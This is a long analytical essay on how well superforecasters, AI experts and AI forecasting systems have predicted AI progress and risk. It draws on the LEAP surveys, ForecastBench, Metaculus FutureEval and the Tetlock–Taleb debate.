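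For most quantities, panellists estimate the values that the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. FRI awards prizes for accuracy under rules that, like the Brier score, reward people for stating what they believe. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000, although the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44 minutes.

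People with ties to effective altruism were again more willing to take part. They made up 14% of the people FRI set out to survey and 28% of those who answered. Employees of the leading AI labs were less willing, and their share fell from 18% to 8%. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the respondents to resemble the original list, the main results barely changed. That is reassuring about the forecasts of AI progress that these first surveys collected, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how interesting a person finds the subject.

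The experts and superforecasters in LEAP's first three surveys mostly agreed, though the experts expected slightly more progress. The experts disagreed far more with each other than with the superforecasters. A quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it below 30%.

FRI misreported the most quotable result from these surveys. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of events. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with catching the mistake.

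The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. Their best forecast of the panel's vote for "rapid" is then 34% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%), well above the 20% probability they give to rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering the wrong question, and nobody knows how many others did.

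FRI corrected the wording. Karger defended asking about the panel's vote because FRI can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal accepts this. But few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and the 23% figure is no longer usable as an estimate of what experts believe.

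### How LEAP's first forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too fast. Several of LEAP's median forecasts have already met their test:

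| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming tasks) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
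| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts 60% | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is the least secure of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 33%, which already matched the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030, but Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader of FRI's post noted that 33% meant five correct answers out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three. Superforecasters also disagreed widely on this question, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

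The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in the field. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and an AI-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for such a result, so by that measure technical expertise in AI was almost no help.

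Todd attributes his errors partly to reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When scores grow at a steady proportional rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will soon forecast too low. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one.

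Checking forecasts before their deadlines overstates how often people were too cautious, because a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it but can't be proved too high until 2030. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed give a fairer test, and these look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The median for computer-use tasks was 60%, against 72.6%, and the one bad miss was a cybersecurity test on which the forecasters were 20 points too low.

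Some specialists expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years, made dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they published a result that counted against it. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, however. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

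### Superforecasters change their minds

By spring 2026 the usual order had reversed on some questions. LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, asked about METR's 80% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks and finds the length of task at which an AI model succeeds a given share of the time. A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its often-quoted 50% horizon, because succeeding four times out of five requires easier tasks.

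According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. METR announced a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

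The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median panellist in both groups gave an 80% chance that most of LEAP's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, superforecasters' median year was 2047 and experts' was 2050. These years are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they aren't the dates by which each group thinks AGI is more likely than not. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would reach 50% several years later.

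Superforecasters had changed their views considerably since the XPT, where they gave AGI, defined by a different test, a 21% chance by 2050. LEAP panellists also twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Updating of this kind was associated with accuracy in the IARPA tournament. However, these updates came after much of the progress was already visible, and forecasters would have no time to update before an event that came with little warning.

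Forecasters who agree about the speed of AI progress can still disagree about its dangers. In a 2025 pilot study with FRI, METR asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would run at three times its 2018–2024 pace for any two years before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long projects, the groups gave similar medians of 20.5% and 18%. But they disagreed about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling within a year. The specialists gave each event more than 18% and the superforecasters less than 0.5%, and assuming much faster AI progress did not close that gap. Eighteen people are too few to trust the exact numbers, but the pattern matches FRI's earlier studies. A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks therefore helps show whose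 forecasts to trust about the speed of progress, but not about its dangers.

### Can anyone forecast decades ahead?

Tetlock has one set of forecasts old enough to test this. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines estimates that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 of the chances that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly and rarely, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance of predicting them.

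Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. Knowledge of a field can therefore help people forecast decades ahead, but only in some fields. Building a nuclear weapon takes years and involves facilities and political decisions that a specialist can follow, while borders can change suddenly when a state collapses. Part of what people disagree about is which of these an AI catastrophe would more closely resemble. The study also does not compare specialists with superforecasters, because its generalists were not selected for their accuracy.

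Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, objects to the whole approach. In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2022), he and his co-authors Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argue that single forecasts are of little use where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Yes-or-no questions are a clear example, because they record whether something happened but not how bad it was.

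A LEAP question from May and June 2026 shows the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. If the true chance is 70% and every such event kills 100 people, the expected number of deaths is 70. If instead one such event in a hundred kills 10 million people and the rest kill 100, the expected number is about 70,000, yet a forecast of 70% earns the same average score in both cases. It would take about a hundred of these events, on average, to see one that kills 10 million people.

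Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False dichotomy alert* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure the extremes. IARPA wanted to help analysts make better probability judgments, and that required questions that resolved quickly. The three see superforecasting and Taleb's approach as complementary. Superforecasters try to catch real threats without raising many false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a ruinous event. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers add that nobody can decide how many false alarms to accept without estimating, at least implicitly, how likely the ruinous event is. They concede that they don't know how much their methods improve judgments of rare disasters.

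That concession is the most important part of the exchange for AI. Forecasters can partly meet Taleb's complaint by estimating how large an effect would be as well as how likely it is, as LEAP's panellists often do. In LEAP's tenth survey, from June and July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Questions about the death of a tenth of humanity also specify a size. But however the questions are worded, there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the answers against.

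### Superforecasters, AI experts or neither

Superforecasters are the only group in these studies selected for the accuracy of their past forecasts. Their careers don't depend on AI being important, and their forecasts about climate technology were less exaggerated than the specialists'. They also changed their minds about AI faster than the experts did. A person with no view of their own could reasonably start from superforecasters' forecasts on most subjects. But superforecasters have done worst on AI, and a habit of expecting slow change would explain both their low forecasts of progress and their low forecasts of catastrophe. The way they were selected may have encouraged this habit, because people who often expected sudden, large changes would probably have scored badly on questions that closed within months.

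The AI questions that have resolved are the best argument for giving the experts more credence. If superforecasters were wrong about AI's speed because they relied on how technologies usually develop, they may be wrong about its dangers for the same reason. The nuclear study also suggests that specialist knowledge can remain useful for decades. But the researchers who expected a Millennium Prize result around 2054 were also experts. The people who came closest extended recent trends and took the answer seriously, which is a different skill from building AI systems.

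Experts' forecasts of catastrophe face a further doubt, because people who fear AI are more likely to choose to study its risks. People who study pandemics also worry about them more than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert on LEAP's broader panel gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The XPT's AI specialists had given 0.35% and 5%. LEAP's experts reached 5% by 2050 only when they assumed rapid progress. The surveys differed in timing as well as participants, but AI advanced faster than expected in the almost four years between them, which one would expect to raise the later figures. Selection probably explains part of the XPT experts' pessimism. That is a reason to give less weight to how many of them agree, though it doesn't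 weaken any particular argument they make.

Karger and colleagues provide much of the reason not to treat either group as an authority. Before the XPT began, they wrote that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT has since failed to find a link between accuracy and views on long-run risk. A good record of forecasting AI may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Whether powerful AI leads to catastrophe depends heavily on what governments and companies do with it, and even the most successful AI forecasters have a weak record of predicting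 that.

On this evidence, forecasters with a good record on AI, from either group, deserve the most credence on factual questions about AI capabilities in the next year or two. Nobody has such a record on catastrophe, so the forecasts there give little more than a range. Even if the superforecasters' median in the XPT for extinction from AI by 2100 (0.38%) is given three times as much weight as the AI experts' median (3%), the average is still about 1%.

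## Can AI systems now forecast as well as superforecasters?

Good Judgment Inc, which carries on the Good Judgment Project's methods, sells forecasts by panels of superforecasters to governments, charities and businesses. It also runs Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can make forecasts and see how accurate they are.

The company's accuracy figures are self-reported. For example, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), scored by the company's own data team, gives the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races, against 0.101 for prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. The superforecasters and the market favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters correctly favoured the Democrat. The superforecasters were also more confident than the market about the Democrats in Ohio and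 Michigan. Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year, so one good judgement about the national mood could explain much of the superforecasters' lead.

### People and statistical models

IARPA next tested whether computers could improve on a crowd's forecasts. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ran for nearly three years until May 2020, paid research teams to build systems that combined human judgement with machine forecasts. The machine forecasts came mostly from simple statistical models that extended a series of past figures, such as oil prices or monthly deaths in a conflict. The rules required these models to work automatically, without an analyst choosing the data or tuning the model for each question.

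The models did poorly in the first trial, in 2018. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, examined 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions, including those of a model they had built. The model's average Brier score was 0.39 on the questions it could answer. Paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk did about as well, and volunteers who saw neither a chart of past data nor the model's forecast did better, scoring 0.28. Seeing a chart slightly improved people's forecasts, but seeing the model's forecast slightly worsened them. Software bugs had made some of the early machine forecasts worse.

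The second trial, from April to November 2019, had 398 questions and looked more successful. One hybrid system, SAGE, randomly assigned 547 paid forecasters to see past data, past data with a machine forecast, or a machine forecast that they could adjust. A control group of 538 used a separate platform with neither past data nor machine forecasts. SAGE's best combined forecasts scored 0.307, about 10% lower than the control group's best score of 0.340. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists a 10% gain over human-only forecasting among the programme's accomplishments.

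Very little of that gain came from adding machine forecasts to the combined forecasts. SAGE's best method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. The SAGE team calculated that the extra people and a better way of combining forecasts accounted for 97% of the gain. The models may have helped indirectly, since many of SAGE's forecasters had seen their predictions. Skilled forecasters did better when they saw these predictions, but average forecasters did not.

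### How ForecastBench works

Large language models can read the news and answer questions for which no data series exists, so they can compete directly with human forecasters. FRI compares the two using ForecastBench, which asks AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Because the answers don't exist yet, no model can have memorised them.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, conflict records and Wikipedia. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. An example is whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally. FRI waits 50 days before ranking a new system because it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably.

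Thirty-nine superforecasters answered a set of questions on a single day, 21 July 2024, and their median forecasts have been the human baseline ever since. Newer AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so FRI adjusts every score for question difficulty.

For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives an event 95%, a forecaster gives it 90%, and it happens. On ForecastBench's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1, the forecaster's error is 0.01 and the market's is 0.0025, so the forecaster is 0.0075 behind. If the market gives another event 40%, the forecaster gives it 50%, and it happens, the forecaster's error is 0.25 and the market's is 0.36. The forecaster is 0.11 ahead, despite a much worse raw score than on the first question. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates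 their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them, adjusting for those forecasters' general skill.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had scored 0.131, and the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continued, the best models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

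Some developers were already claiming to match superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But the questions had already been resolved, and a system that searches the web can accidentally find the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that the system's developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 live markets, which they agreed were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

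In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI led the AI entrants overall and was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

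Cassi's system divides the work into steps:

1. It breaks the question into smaller questions and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves current information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models make forecasts.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Combining several estimates was also part of the Good Judgment Project's training.

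FRI's claim that the top systems are "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters is weaker than it may sound. For Cassi, the test gave *p* = 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The data are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Half of the superforecasters' overall score rests on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August, and so small a sample could easily hide a modest difference. FRI describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

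### The 2024 baseline

Good Judgment Inc replied a week later in *Not So Fast*, objecting that FRI was comparing constantly improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The company has an interest in the answer, since AI forecasters could replace what it sells, but FRI accepts part of the objection. The superforecasters and the latest systems answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty, which FRI says becomes less reliable with time.

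The objection about working alone is also fair, because teams beat individuals in the IARPA tournament. Superforecasters there often updated their forecasts, but an AI system on ForecastBench gets only one forecast per market question too, so the lack of updating handicaps both sides. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a group of superforecasters is unfair to the model. A group's median usually beats most of its members. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with a forecast that is better than a typical superforecaster's but worse than one from a team of superforecasters working as they normally would.

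FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, in which superforecasters and AI systems would again get the same questions. It had not published any results by early December.

### Help from the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and his colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated that price. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. Its score of 0.101 therefore depended a good deal on other people's forecasts.

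Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed the market questions to find out which entrants improved on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus says these entries lost to the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which no entrant saw and which was slightly more accurate. Even against the price entrants did see, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about three-quarters, did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

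FRI also runs its own basic models, which can't search for news, with and without the price. Dominus reports that they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

Cassi's entry and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market. Each was ahead of it by about 0.02 Brier points, which would be significant if these were the only two tests. Cassi is therefore unlikely to be just copying the market price, since that would give it no lead. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and at least one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Parity on market questions therefore means that Cassi and the superforecasters improve on a crowd's forecast by similar amounts. It is weaker evidence of how either would do without a crowd's forecast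 to start from.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of AI forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system's forecasts matched the market's, and according to its own explanation it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company says superforecasters did better and were certain of a cut in September 2025, while the AI put the probability below 90%. The sample is small, because the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, and the company's forecasters specialise in this subject.

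### A live contest with professionals

Metaculus's FutureEval avoids both the old baseline and the shared starting price. It asks AI bots and ten professional forecasters the same new questions. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their track records on its own site. They are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, so a result against one group may not apply to the other.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares the professionals and bots on 99 questions from spring 2026, some of which required a number or a choice among several options. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on a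 separate set of questions.

For each question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and professionals gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15. The averages so far are:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
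| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny, equivalent to the professionals always giving 70% to the right answer and the bots always giving 69.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports *p* = 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 94% of the time by chance. Good Judgment's July statement that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin" fairly describes most of the earlier seasons but not 2026.

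The best individual forecasters were still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Combining forecasts helped the professionals less than it helped the bots, perhaps because the professionals could read each other's forecasts. Adding more bots did not help, however, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition between people and machines. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he too has an interest in bots doing well, but the leaderboard is public.

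### Where parity is untested

Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen within a few months, but decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports, based on conversations with FRI's staff, that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, and FRI was preparing a new test.

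Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. A recession may be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but perhaps only because a weak economy helps the opposition to win. Nobody can rerun the election to check, so FRI is experimenting with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

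Progress in AI itself seems to be another weak point. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that AI solved one by September. AI forecasters may expect slow change because superforecasters do. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

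Nobody has shown that AI systems match superforecasters on long-range questions either. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but it can score a forecast only after the question resolves. The superforecasters' score includes some questions that took about two years to resolve. Cassi's leading entry dates from 10 May 2026, so every resolved question counted in its July ranking took at most about ten weeks.
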